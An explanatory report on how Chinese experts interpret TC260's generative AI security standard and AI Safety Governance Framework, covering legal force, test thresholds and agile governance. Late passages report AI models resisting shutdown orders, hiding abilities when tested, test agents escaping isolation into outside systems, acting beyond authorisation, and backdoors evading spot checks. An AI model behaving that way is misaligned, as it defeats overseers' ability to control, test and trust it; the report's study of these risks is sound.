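# How Chinese officials, legal scholars and technical experts have interpreted TC260's AI safety documents

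## What did TC260 publish, and who interprets it in China?

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes China's national cybersecurity standards and many of its standards for artificial intelligence. In February 2024 it published security requirements for generative AI services, which later developed into a national standard. That September it published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists AI risks and recommends countermeasures, and it has revised the Framework every September since. China plans a comprehensive AI law but has not enacted one, so companies there look to documents like these for much of the detail on how to handle AI risks. Officials, legal scholars and engineers explain the documents in articles on the internet regulator's website, on state television, in journals and in think-tank reports. Their explanations cover matters that the documents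 only partly settle, such as how far a company has to follow a document that has no legal force of its own.

### The committee and the regulator

TC260 is formally part of the standards system. The Standardization Administration of China formed it, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). In its work on AI, however, TC260 follows the lead of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call the CAC the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, and place TC260 under it alongside CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre. TC260 describes the relationship more mildly in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), saying that it works "under the guidance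 of" the CAC.

The newsletter Geopolitechs gives a blunter account in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. It says that after issuing its rules on generative AI, the CAC was in no hurry to issue more binding law, and that it maintains its influence through TC260's yearly updates. This is an outsider's guess at motive, but it is consistent with the timing, since all three versions of the Framework came out during the national Cybersecurity Week, the CAC's own annual event. News reports sometimes don't mention the committee at all. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes version 3.0 to "the Chinese government", which makes a standards committee's guidance sound more authoritative than it is.

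### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". English speakers in the field tend to use "safety" for harm from a system's own faults or from accidents, and "security" for harm from attackers or hostile states. TC260 used "security" in the English title of its 2024 requirements and "safety" in the English title of the Framework, though both Chinese titles use *anquan*. Translators do not always follow the committee's wording. Xinhua, for example, called the first Framework a "security governance framework".

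Either translation is defensible, because the Chinese category is wide. TC260's list of risks inherent to AI includes models generating false information, attackers poisoning training data, and "individual countries" using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. An English-speaking engineer would call the first a safety risk and the second a security risk, and might not count the third as either.

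The word *anquan* also links the Framework to older political language. The Framework's principles begin with a "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" view of *anquan*, a phrase familiar from Chinese diplomacy, followed by the formula that development and *anquan* deserve equal weight. English versions of that formula usually use "security" for *anquan*. A Chinese commentator who praises the balance between development and *anquan* may be thinking of a chatbot's errors, the stability of the state, or both, and readers often can't tell which from the sentence.

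### The documents, 2024 to 2026

TC260-003, "Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service", is a technical document from February 2024. It sets requirements for the training data, models and safeguards of companies that offer generative AI to the public in China, and includes tests for checking them. The national standard that developed from it, GB/T 45654-2025, covers mostly the same topics. The standards authorities issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number means it is a recommended standard.

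The Framework is broader and looser. TC260 released version 1.0 in Guangzhou on 9 September 2024, with four parts covering principles, risks, technical measures and safety guidelines. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reprinted the English text in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The text says the Framework was meant to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal, and to promote consensus among governments, companies, research institutes and others.

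TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, keeping the same structure but adding a good deal of material. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* attributes most of the changes to a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024), published on the day of the first release, had already reported a tiered and category-based system for managing AI applications. Version 2.0 added criteria for grading. According to Sheehan and Singer, a risk's grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what it is for and how widely people use it. They also point to much fuller treatment of open-source models, job losses and the danger that terrorists could learn from AI systems how to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. TC260 also added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, with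 an appendix on trustworthy AI to support it.

Accounts differ on whether the first version covered "derivative" risks, such as effects on employment and ethics. In an interview for CCTV News (央视新闻), in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that version 1.0 concentrated on risks inherent to the technology and risks that arise in its application, and that derivative risks were added in 2.0. Geopolitechs lists all three kinds of risk in version 1.0. That version mentioned the effects of AI on employment and the social order, in a sentence that Sheehan and Singer quote and call brief and ambiguous, but it had no separate category for them. Wen's account is therefore the better guide to how the text was organised, though Geopolitechs' list is a fair guide to the topics it mentioned.

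TC260 released Version 3.0 in Jinan on 14 September 2026. In the preface, TC260 says it revised the document because AI had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. The risks now include separate headings for AI agents, which plan and act with some independence, and for embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. A new appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up about nine of the 48 pages of the Chinese text. TC260 also added a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, citing industry reports of models that kept working after a user ordered them to shut down and models that hid their abilities once they detected a test.

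### Expert readings and their neighbours

An expert reading (专家解读) is a signed article that explains a new official document. The CAC publishes or republishes it, usually on its website and soon after the document itself. Most of the writers are law professors or senior researchers at institutes that work for ministries, and the regulator has asked, or at least selected, them to explain its text. Most readings open with why the document is timely, go through its main points in order, often under three or four headings, and close with what ministries and companies should do next. Any doubts tend to appear in that last part, as tasks for the future.

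Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who specialises in cybersecurity, wrote a commentary on Framework 2.0. The framework covers nearly thirty risks, and the list alone does not show which ones its drafters worry about most. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong singled out the discussion of extreme risks as one of the most important updates. He thought it had brought existential dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction developed with AI or AI whose behaviour escapes control, "into policy considerations". China Daily cites a commentary by Hong, possibly the same one, which argues that the new principle about loss of control must guard against runaway risks to human survival and keep AI firmly in human hands. Both English accounts give Hong's conclusions but little of his reasoning.

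The journal article *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng 翁, 2025) defends a thesis against other scholars, which expert readings seldom do. It argues that earlier research treats AI risk too much like ordinary social risk, examining the process and the outcome but neglecting the people responsible and the long-term effects. It proposes designing safety limits with an AI "Chernobyl" in mind. The article was revised between April and May 2025. Journal scholarship still has ties to the state. Weng is a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, and the article acknowledges funding from the National Social Science Fund for a project on national security law.

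Wen, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, gave CCTV News a few short answers within two days of the release of version 3.0. In one question, the interviewer took it as given that the Framework is guidance and not compulsory law, and asked only how companies could be brought to act on it.

Think tanks and law firms have their own interests when they interpret TC260's documents. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) is a report on AI safety governance from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry rather than the CAC. The report builds on CAICT's own white papers and its 2022 safety framework, and it offers companies an action framework. CAICT therefore produces guidance as well as interpreting other people's. AnJie Broad Law Firm's *Facing AI, Employing A Safe Approach* (2024) is an English-language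 note on version 1.0, published three weeks after its release. Notes like this tell clients what a new document means for their business, and they also advertise the firm.

### Drafters as commentators

The release notice for version 3.0, which Xinhuanet (新华网) republished from the CAC's WeChat account as *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies (中国网络空间研究院) and the CAC's data and technology support centre among the bodies that helped TC260 draft the text. Three days after the release, state television carried CCTV News's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an explanation of the new version. Two of its three named speakers were Li Yangchun, deputy director of an institute within the Academy, and Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the support centre. (Wang's caption has 中央网信办, the name that the CAC uses as a Communist Party office.) The third, Tang Ning, came from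 a cybersecurity industry association.

CCTV News gave the speakers' positions and introduced their explanations with "experts say", but it did not mention that Li's and Wang's employers had worked on the document. Someone who saw only this report would have taken the two men for outside specialists. The notice lists institutions but no individuals, so it is unclear whether either man helped draft the document.

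The overlap predates version 3.0, as some of the earliest public praise for both previous versions of the Framework came from the organisations behind them. MLex reported that on the day of the first release, Gao Lin, then head of the CAC's Cyber Security Coordination Bureau, counted the Framework among the government's "landmark achievements". CNCERT organised the drafting of version 2.0, and the CAC's announcement, in Geopolitechs' translation, ends with a CNCERT official's assessment that the new version balanced innovation with governance and deepened consensus.

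A university post does not prove that a commentator was uninvolved in the drafting either. According to Sheehan and Singer, the acknowledgements in version 2.0 include universities and research laboratories as well as companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The notice for version 3.0 names two drafting bodies, then adds unnamed "professional institutions, research institutes and companies". Wen's university is not one of the named bodies, which is some evidence that he is an outsider, but not conclusive.

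This commentary is good evidence of how the people behind a document want companies to understand it, but much weaker evidence of what Chinese specialists think of it. The CAC decides which readings to publish, and it would be unlikely to choose a professor who considered the Framework misguided. Multiple approving readings would therefore not count as independent approvals, and the absence of hostile ones is little evidence that few experts are hostile. Sheehan and Singer say the readings are an imperfect guide to future regulation but do show how influential scholars interpret the text. Geopolitechs adds that Chinese academics argue intensely about AI governance and that much of the argument seems to have little effect on policy. If that is right, the official readings can agree with one another even while academics disagree in journals.

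Wang's remarks deserve more weight than Li's because they are an admission, from inside one of the drafting bodies, that China does not yet have some of the checks the Framework presupposes. Li told CCTV News that China's approach offered the world a practical reference, but such praise is expected from a deputy director at a drafting institution. Wang said China still lacked routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. He also said that rules for risks that cut across data security and privacy needed work. He was criticising compliance in practice, not the Framework itself. His centre provides technical support to the regulator and might well do some of that testing, so he has an interest in pointing out the gap.

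## How binding do Chinese experts think the documents are?

Chinese lawyers mostly treat TC260-003 as something a company must follow in practice to offer a chatbot to the public, although the document has no legal force of its own. They treat the Framework as voluntary. The main reason for the difference is that a binding regulation requires companies to carry out a security assessment, and TC260-003 sets out what the assessment covers. No regulation requires anything similar under the Framework.

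### How TC260-003 gets its force

In July 2023 the CAC and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which are binding. Article 17 covers services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", roughly those that could sway public opinion or help people organise. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Lawyers at Han Kun (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, called these two duties the core regulatory requirement for such products. Research and internal company uses fall outside the Measures, as Zou and Zhang (2025) explain in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*.

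The Measures did not specify what the assessment should check. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, published on the day TC260 publicised the final text of TC260-003, describes the process and criteria under Article 17 as ambiguous. TC260-003 supplied the detail. When a company files, it runs the assessment in Chapter 9 and submits a report signed by senior staff, including its legal representative.

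The instruction that companies conduct safety assessments when they file is easy to misread in English. In the translation of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), companies that file "should conduct safety assessments". Elsewhere in the translation, "should" marks a recommendation. But the Chinese sentence contains neither 应 (shall) nor 宜 (should). It follows a statement that providers "need to follow" (需遵循) the requirements, and it reads more like a description of the procedure than a suggestion.

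### What a company has to test

The tests look for 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals' rights, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical information. The main tests have these minimum samples and pass marks:

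| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of all 31 risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all items | 98% free of all 31 risks |
| The model's answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions for each of three methods: people, keywords and a classifier | 90% free of all 31 risks, by each method |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | refuses at least 95% |
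| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | refuses at most 5% |

The company also has to check each source of training data. It may not use a source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", which here mainly means content with any of the first 29 risks.

Suppose a company has a training set of one million text items. Reviewers draw 4,000 at random, and at least 3,840 of them must be clean. If the reviewers find problems in 150, the pass rate is 96.25% and the set passes. Software then has to check at least 100,000 items. If it checks exactly 100,000, no more than 2,000 may have problems. If it finds 2,500, the pass rate is 97.5% and the set fails, even if it passed the manual review. The company could lose more data under the limit on sources. If 20,000 items came from one web forum and 6% of those were illegal or unhealthy, the company would have to drop all 20,000,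 although the 1,200 bad items are only 0.12% of the whole set.

The company tests the model itself with question banks that it builds. The main bank should hold at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and the two banks for testing refusals should hold at least 500 each. The Chinese text uses the verb 宜 ("should") for these sizes, so they are recommendations, while the pass marks are requirements. The questions the model should answer include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company can't pass by making the model refuse everything political.

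A company that fails a test can still continue the process. It can mark the provision "does not conform" and either prove that another measure is just as safe or explain what it has done so far and how it plans to meet the requirement. The report then concludes that the company partly meets the requirements. TC260 did not say whether the CAC should accept such a report, so the CAC is free to decide.

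### Is it a condition for launching a service?

Practising lawyers describe TC260-003 as guidance. Wang, Zhao and Cao (2025) of Global Law Office, a large Chinese firm, call it "a key reference" for companies that want to register with the CAC. Their chapter in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* adds that authorities also refer to such standards when they interpret and enforce regulations. The China chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), written by King & Wood Mallesons, another large firm, calls TC260-003 a guideline document that gives providers an effective way to carry out the assessment. Neither description makes the document compulsory, but a company that wants its filing to succeed has little reason to use a different method.

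Zou, at an Australian university, and Zhang, at the China University of Political Science and Law, call TC260-003 a set of "mandatory technical standards". This is legally wrong, because mandatory national standards form a separate category and TC260-003 was not a national standard at all, though it describes practice more accurately. Geopolitechs distinguishes industry-led standards, which promote good practice, from documents that regulators want, which are often provisional but which companies widely follow. It puts TC260-003 in the second group, partly because no other official document at the time dealt specifically with generative AI security.

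The filing itself is clearly a condition of launch. Legal 500's 2026 guide, *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, says that providers covered by the filing rules must first complete the filing, along with a security assessment where one applies. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* warns that the CAC may take down public AI services that have not filed, especially those with many users or illegal content. App stores also enforce such rules. Han Kun reports that on 31 July 2023 a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services because they lacked the licences required to operate in China.

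That removal came seven months before TC260-003 existed, so it is evidence of how seriously companies take permission to operate, but not of how seriously they take a 96% pass mark. Services under Article 17 in effect have to do the assessment before they can launch. It is less certain that every pass mark is a hard condition. Showing that would require a filing that the CAC rejected because the company missed a pass mark.

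### Can companies meet the thresholds, and at what cost?

A short search found no Chinese study of whether companies can meet the thresholds, and no expert reading of TC260-003 or the national standard that followed it. The list of drafters is some indirect evidence that companies can meet them. It includes Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, SenseTime and Zhipu, which all had their own models to put through the tests and are unlikely to have supported limits they could not meet. The drafters also included academics, among them Hong Yanqing, who later commented on Framework 2.0.

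The list is weaker evidence about smaller companies, though it includes a few start-ups. Some of the compliance work is the same regardless of a company's size. A start-up's reviewers have to check at least 4,000 training items, just as Alibaba's do, and the start-up should update its keyword list every week and its question banks every month.

TC260-003 requires a company that builds its service on another developer's foundation model to choose one that the developer has filed with the regulator. Many Chinese start-ups were then using Llama 2, an American open model, and Geopolitechs warned that strict enforcement would hurt them. It thought the rule might signal that the government wanted China to have its own models. But services that connect to another company's model can register through a simpler process than the standard one, and Wang and colleagues report that 105 had done so by the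 end of 2024.

### What changed in the national standard

TC260 began turning the document into a national standard within two months. On 28 April 2024 its secretariat invited companies to join pilot trials, according to SESEC's *China's Latest Progress on National Standards for Generative AI Security*. Companies would assess themselves, and a technical support group would train them and answer questions. SESEC expected the trials to reveal practical problems, so their results would be among the best evidence on whether the thresholds are realistic.

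GB/T 45654-2025 ranks higher than its predecessor, but that did not make its requirements binding. According to Legal 500, recommended national standards are not legally enforceable, though regulators and companies widely refer to them when they judge compliance. The new standard's text is also softer in places. TC260 dropped the sentence about running the assessment when a company files, and its introduction now says more loosely that the standard supports filing, testing and evaluation.

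The list of 31 risks and most of the numerical tests are now in annexes that TC260 marked as informative (资料性), meaning they are for reference. Two thresholds remain requirements in the main text, 5% for a data source and 90% for the model's answers. The 90% threshold still depends on an annex, because an answer passes only if it contains none of the 31 risks listed there. In theory a company could propose a different measurement method, but it would still have to reach 90% against the same list.

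Some of the reference tests became more demanding. Reviewers now draw 4,000 items from each type of training data, so a company that trains on text, images and audio would check at least 12,000. The standard also adds rules for models that run on a user's own device and regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

Other provisions disappeared, including the assessment of the chip and software supply chain, the passage that let companies explain why they did not conform, and the duty to use a filed foundation model. Removing that duty seems to help the start-ups Geopolitechs worried about, but the CAC can presumably still ask which model a service runs on when the company files.

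There is little published comment on these changes. The most direct is in CSET's introduction to its English translation of the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). CSET doubts how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

Chinese scholars have written more about why regulators need such standards. Yi and Yang (2026), in *生成式人工智能数据安全风险评估的标准化研究*, argue that statutes state only general duties and that agencies lack the staff and expertise to work out the details. A standard assessment report gives the agency something concrete to check. They think GB/T 45654-2025 and its sister standards cover most stages from data collection to service, but leave gaps in implementation and in how the standards fit together. Zheng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Research on the Standardization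 Development Status, Challenges, and Countermeasures*, are less satisfied and call the standardisation of generative AI an early-stage effort with too few standards. Both articles appeared in *Standard Science*, whose contributors probably want more standards.

Yi and Yang call the triggers that require a company to assess its data security "rigid" when they come from laws and regulations, and "semi-rigid" (半刚性) when they come from sector rules and standards. They do not apply "semi-rigid" to TC260-003 or its successor, but it suits both documents better than "voluntary" or "mandatory" does.

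### Wen Yuheng's yardstick

The Framework is not backed by a provision like Article 17, but Wen Yuheng gave two other reasons for companies to take it seriously in his interview with CCTV News. First, he said that although the Framework is not compulsory, it is a yardstick (标尺) that regulators can measure a company against, so the company should make sure beforehand that it meets it. Second, he said that companies that voluntarily take the recommended steps will earn more trust from consumers and users.

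Wen was describing what regulators can do, which is not evidence that they do it. China Daily's English version is equally cautious, calling the yardstick a "benchmark" and saying that regulators "may" use it. The idea is plausible for the reason Yi and Yang give, which is that an agency with few specialists would find a ready-made list useful. But the Framework is harder to measure with than TC260-003, because an inspector would have to decide how much of a recommended countermeasure is enough. The inspector would also need a binding rule on which to base any penalty, and the Framework could at most help to interpret that rule.

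The argument about trust depends on users knowing which companies follow the Framework. Few chatbot users are likely to have heard of TC260, and a company's own claim to comply is weak evidence. Business customers are more likely to care, since they can ask a supplier for proof and write the Framework into a contract.

### Guidance, or a preview of later rules?

The more modest view is that the Framework is simply guidance. Legal 500, which covers the versions up to 2.0, says that it is not legally binding and recommends it to organisations setting up their own AI governance. King & Wood Mallesons writes in Chambers that the national AI ethics norms of 2021 encourage ethical AI "but lack teeth", and a sceptic could say the same of the Framework.

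Legal 500 also states that the Framework has influenced later regulations and technical standards, though the sentence gives no example. If so, it gives companies a preview of later rules. The rules on labelling AI-generated content are a precedent. TC260 issued voluntary labelling guidelines in August 2023, and Zou and Zhang explain that such guidelines let regulators see whether companies will adopt a practice before making it mandatory. The CAC released a draft regulation and a draft mandatory standard in September 2024, and the final regulation took effect a year later. But labelling is one narrow technical duty, while the Framework covers issues ranging from poisoned data to unemployment, so parts of it could become law in the same way while the rest remains advice.

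How regulators and courts use the Framework would help to decide between these views. An inspection checklist or an order to fix a problem would support Wen if it cited the Framework, as would a court judgment that relied on it to decide how careful a company should have been. Legal 500 describes a case in which a Hangzhou court held that an AI platform can be liable for copyright infringement if it fails to take reasonable measures to review and manage content. A judge in such a case needs a standard for what is reasonable, and the Framework could be one source.

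The CAC's nationwide enforcement campaign of April 2026 provides little evidence about whether the Framework is binding. Its targets included missing filings, poor management of training data and unlabelled AI content. Binding rules already covered all of these, so the CAC could have run the same campaign without the Framework.

Later rules that reuse the Framework's categories or recommendations would support the view that it previews regulation. Some overlap is likely anyway, because TC260 writes both the Framework and many of the standards. A drafting note that cites the Framework as a source, or a recommendation that becomes a duty almost word for word, would be stronger evidence. If regulators continue to cite only binding rules and companies that ignore the Framework face no consequences, it is probably just guidance.

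## What do they mean by balancing development with security, and by agile governance?

Chinese officials and scholars agree that the country should pursue AI development and *anquan* together, but few explain what to do when the two conflict. Wen Yuheng comes closest, with a rule that safeguards should tighten as risk rises and loosen as it falls. Agile governance means that rules and recommendations should change as quickly as the technology does. Both ideas depend on being able to measure risk, which several insiders admit China often can't do yet.

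### Two aims and no ranking

In the principles of Framework 3.0, TC260 calls innovative development the "first priority" (第一要务) and risk prevention the "starting point and end goal" (出发点和落脚点). The same sentence gives development and *anquan* equal weight. An official can quote the words about innovation to promote the industry or the words about risk to stop a product.

Reporters were already reading the formula in opposite ways in 2024. MLex wrote that version 1.0 prioritised innovative development. Two days later, Qiu (2024) wrote in the China Daily article *Governance framework promotes AI security* that the framework fostered innovation "while prioritizing the prevention and mitigation of AI security risks".

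Gao Lin, the CAC official who praised version 1.0 on the day of its release, did not rank the two aims either. According to MLex, he said the Framework had refined three ideas from the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023: tiered classification, agile governance and shared governance. A government could use these methods whichever aim it cared about more. The industry comment in Qiu's report was less relevant to the question. Liu Hui, a vice-president of Topsec, talked about how AI could detect cyber threats and reduce the need for human staff. Topsec sells cybersecurity products, so it has little reason to see a conflict between development and security.

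Commentators on version 2.0 paid more attention to grading. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an article for the state-run Science and Technology Daily, highlighted graded responses to risk and regular updates to countermeasures, and concluded that China wanted to advance security and innovation "in equal measure". In *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, Yao Xu (2025), a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, used an older political phrase, "two hands, both strong", to describe the Chinese approach. Yao warned that risks could spiral if innovation outran governance, and that poor governance could stifle innovation. Yao proposed "full-cycle" governance, in which developers consider security from the design stage, regulators vary their oversight at deployment, and monitoring continues while the system runs. The article does not mention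 the Framework, although TC260 had released version 2.0 earlier that month.

By 2026, commentators could use the formula to support quite different emphases. In *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a Fudan report on global AI governance, Yao and colleagues (2026) use "equal weight" to describe a worldwide shift towards development. They still regard safety as a bottom line, but they see access to technology and its industrial use moving up the agenda. In a Guangming Daily article, *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱*, Cao (2026) quotes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who said that in the age of AI, failing to develop is itself the greatest insecurity. Xiao's claim makes sense because *anquan* covers the security of a country that falls behind as well as the safety of a product. But it also makes development part of security, so any delay to development counts as a harm to security.

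### Wen's dynamic balance

When CCTV News asked Wen how to balance development and security, he described a "dynamic balance" (动态平衡) with no fixed point. He said safeguards should be stricter if innovators discover that a risk is fairly high, and requirements should be looser if the risk is lower.

The Framework's risk grading makes the rule somewhat more specific. In version 3.0, TC260 keeps the three criteria from version 2.0 (setting, intelligence and scale of use) and devotes an appendix to the principles of grading. SESEC lists the five grades in version 2.0 as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

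The following example applies the three criteria and five grades to an invented AI agent that reads messages, plans a task and operates other software. TC260 has not graded any such product.

| | Design studio | Hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Books rooms and drafts emails | Orders medicines and reassigns beds without asking staff |
| Where people use it | Ordinary office work | Medical care |
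| How intelligent it is | Same underlying model | Same underlying model |
| How widely people use it | 12 employees | 40 hospitals |
| Illustrative grade | Low | Major |
| Plausible safeguards | A log of actions and an undo button | Narrow permissions, human approval of orders, tests before each update and a way to stop the agent |

If the hospitals then let the agent recommend orders but not place them, its grade might fall to "considerable", and the group could test it less often. If the studio gave its agent access to clients' bank accounts, that agent's grade would rise even though the model was the same. Wen's rule is attractive because a single set of requirements for the model would be too strict for the studio or too loose for the hospitals.

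The rule works less well when nobody notices that the risk has changed. A model update could make the hospital agent more capable while its grade still reflected the previous version. A company that grades its own product also saves money by choosing a low grade. Some harms are hard to reverse, so people may discover too late that a risk was high.

Yao and colleagues call this last problem a Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone understands its harms and hardest once society depends on it. They write that nobody has settled when to intervene, and that nobody can verify afterwards whether a government struck the right balance. They propose that international rules set firm red lines for the gravest dangers, such as highly autonomous systems escaping control or AI attacks on power grids, and regulate flexibly where the stakes are lower.

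A sliding scale with fixed limits is a better rule than a sliding scale alone, and the Framework allows for it. TC260 pairs tolerance for innovation with a "safety bottom line" covering threats to the public, national security and human survival. Wen's interviewer said that version 3.0 drew red lines for the download and use of open-source models. Wen replied by citing the dynamic balance and did not explain how red lines fit into it.

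### Does safety hold back innovation?

Wen told CCTV News that it does not, because innovation without safety does more damage and so, judged by its effect on society, is not necessarily "truly effective innovation". China Daily's English version omits this conclusion and says only that innovation without safety could become destructive.

The omitted step makes the claim partly true by definition. If unsafe products do not count as effective innovation, then blocking them does not reduce effective innovation. But safeguards can also delay products that would have been harmless without them, raise their prices or persuade small companies not to build them. Wen's argument leaves out these effects.

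In Cao's article, Xiao made the testable claim that a serious AI accident would damage public trust and so slow the adoption of AI across the industry. CAICT makes a related argument in its January 2026 report, which calls unsolved problems such as false answers and polluted data a serious obstacle to the benefits of AI. In CAICT's own tests, language models gave false or unsupported output more than 10% of the time, and models that also handle images or other media did so more than 30% of the time. A bank or hospital might reasonably refuse to buy such a product, and safeguards that lowered the rate would help to sell it. The figures show that the problem exists, but not that the safeguards CAICT recommends would earn back their cost.

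Zheng Youde (2026), in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, a commentary for the business outlet Yicai, asks policymakers to consider what is lost when too little AI is developed and used. Zheng borrows the point from Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, who argues that American debates neglect this loss. Zheng also cites World Trade Organization simulations in which AI raises global output by 12–13% by 2040 if countries narrow the digital divide and adopt suitable policies. The simulations don't estimate how much of that gain a given safety rule would sacrifice. Still, Zheng is right that regulators can't judge a safeguard only by the harm it prevents. Safety requirements probably help innovation where buyers fear failures, and slow it where low-risk products have to pass expensive tests.

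### Agile governance in practice

In version 3.0, TC260 describes agile governance as a mechanism that "runs alongside" (随行伴跑) the technology, detecting changes and responding quickly. Wen cited the yearly revisions as his example and described their pace as "small steps, quick run" (小步快跑).

Some evidence suggests that the revisions are quick. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Version 3.0 appeared in September with a passage on models that escape isolation during tests and break into real outside systems. TC260 did not name the companies, but the description fits. The timing was also lucky, because if the incident had happened in October, companies would have waited eleven months for the next edition.

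Another instrument is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a new product under supervision while regulators tolerate some mistakes. Li Yangchun, whose institution helped to draft version 3.0, told CCTV News that China had used sandboxes to give innovators room for error and had established a mechanism that runs alongside the technology. Both phrases come almost word for word from the Framework, which presents them as principles to follow and, in a later heading, calls for building a sandbox environment. Li spoke as if China had already done these things, but he gave no example of a sandbox or of a company that had used one.

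Li was more specific about testing. He described periodic assessments, with extra tests in emergencies, whose content and scope change with the technology. In his three-layer system, companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Financial auditing follows a similar logic. A company knows its product best but has a reason to present it favorably, an outside tester has less reason to do so, and the chance of a spot check discourages both from cheating. The regulator can then supervise many companies without testing every model itself.

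### The tests that are missing

The layers are only as good as the tests that people run in them, and Wang Zhiwei acknowledged in the same CCTV report that China lacks routine tests for poisoned data, backdoors and weak guardrails. Ordinary use may not expose these faults. A model with a backdoor can answer thousands of normal questions correctly, so a company could honestly report a clean result, and a spot check that repeated the same questions would also find nothing wrong. The national standard for generative AI already calls for regular backdoor checks, but Wang's remark suggests that China does not yet have adequate means to meet this requirement.

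CAICT is blunter, calling the means of identifying and testing AI risks severely inadequate and saying that the industry lacks agreed test methods, datasets and measures. Nobody can therefore reliably compare results from different testing bodies. The lack of agreed methods is a serious problem for Li's system, because a third party that uses a different method can't really verify a company's result, and it also weakens Wen's rule. CAICT notes that Chinese diplomacy and international standards call for assessing or grading risks, but that developers struggle to put these abstract principles into practice. Companies that use AI also have trouble, since they can't calculate the probability that a system will displace workers or help someone make a biological weapon.

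CAICT helps run a safety benchmark and is leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risk, so it benefits if companies believe better tests are needed. But its account agrees with that of Wang, who works for a different part of the government. CAICT also concedes that its understanding of AI safety is limited, because it rests on today's technology and on risks that have already appeared. It therefore recommends a "dynamic" view of safety, by which it means expecting unknown risks and designing defences for the whole life of a system. It warns companies against relying on one patch after another. Yearly revisions of a risk list could easily become that kind of patching if companies did nothing between editions.

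### Did the revisions change anyone's obligations?

The revisions mostly changed the list of risks and the advice. The Framework is voluntary, so no edition could create a legal duty by itself. The release notice for version 3.0 on Xinhuanet claims only that TC260 kept the Framework's core logic, updated the classification of risks, and "optimised and adjusted" the technical and governance measures.

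Some of the advice would be demanding if regulators enforced it. MLex reported that version 1.0 proposed registering AI systems that exceed a certain level of computing power or operate in particular industries, and using digital certificates to identify AI systems that serve the public. Neither Wen nor Li mentioned these proposals when they explained version 3.0 on television. TC260 may not have abandoned them, but commentators have paid more attention to each year's new risks than to what became of earlier recommendations.

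Obligations are more likely to change through other documents. China Briefing, a news service for foreign investors, describes a draft standard that turns grading into a procedure for developers and operators. They would classify an application by its setting, capabilities and task (such as generating content, supporting a decision or controlling something autonomously), then assign it one of five security levels. The hospital agent in the illustration would move from autonomous control to decision support when staff took back the power to place orders. A procedure like this could let inspectors check dynamic balance, especially if a binding rule later required the procedure.

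### Why agents and loss of control moved up the agenda

Wen called the new headings for agents and embodied AI a sign of a "structural" change. He said that people in the internet age carried their behaviour from the physical world into a virtual one, and that agents reverse this direction because their actions in virtual space affect the physical world.

Other experts point to real cases and test results. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told CCTV News, in *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), that demands for human control had become more concrete because people could now investigate real cases of risks they once explored through scenarios. Cao reports that Britain's AI Security Institute ran 122 rounds of tests on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the models acted beyond their authorisation in 10 rounds, with 19 violations in total.

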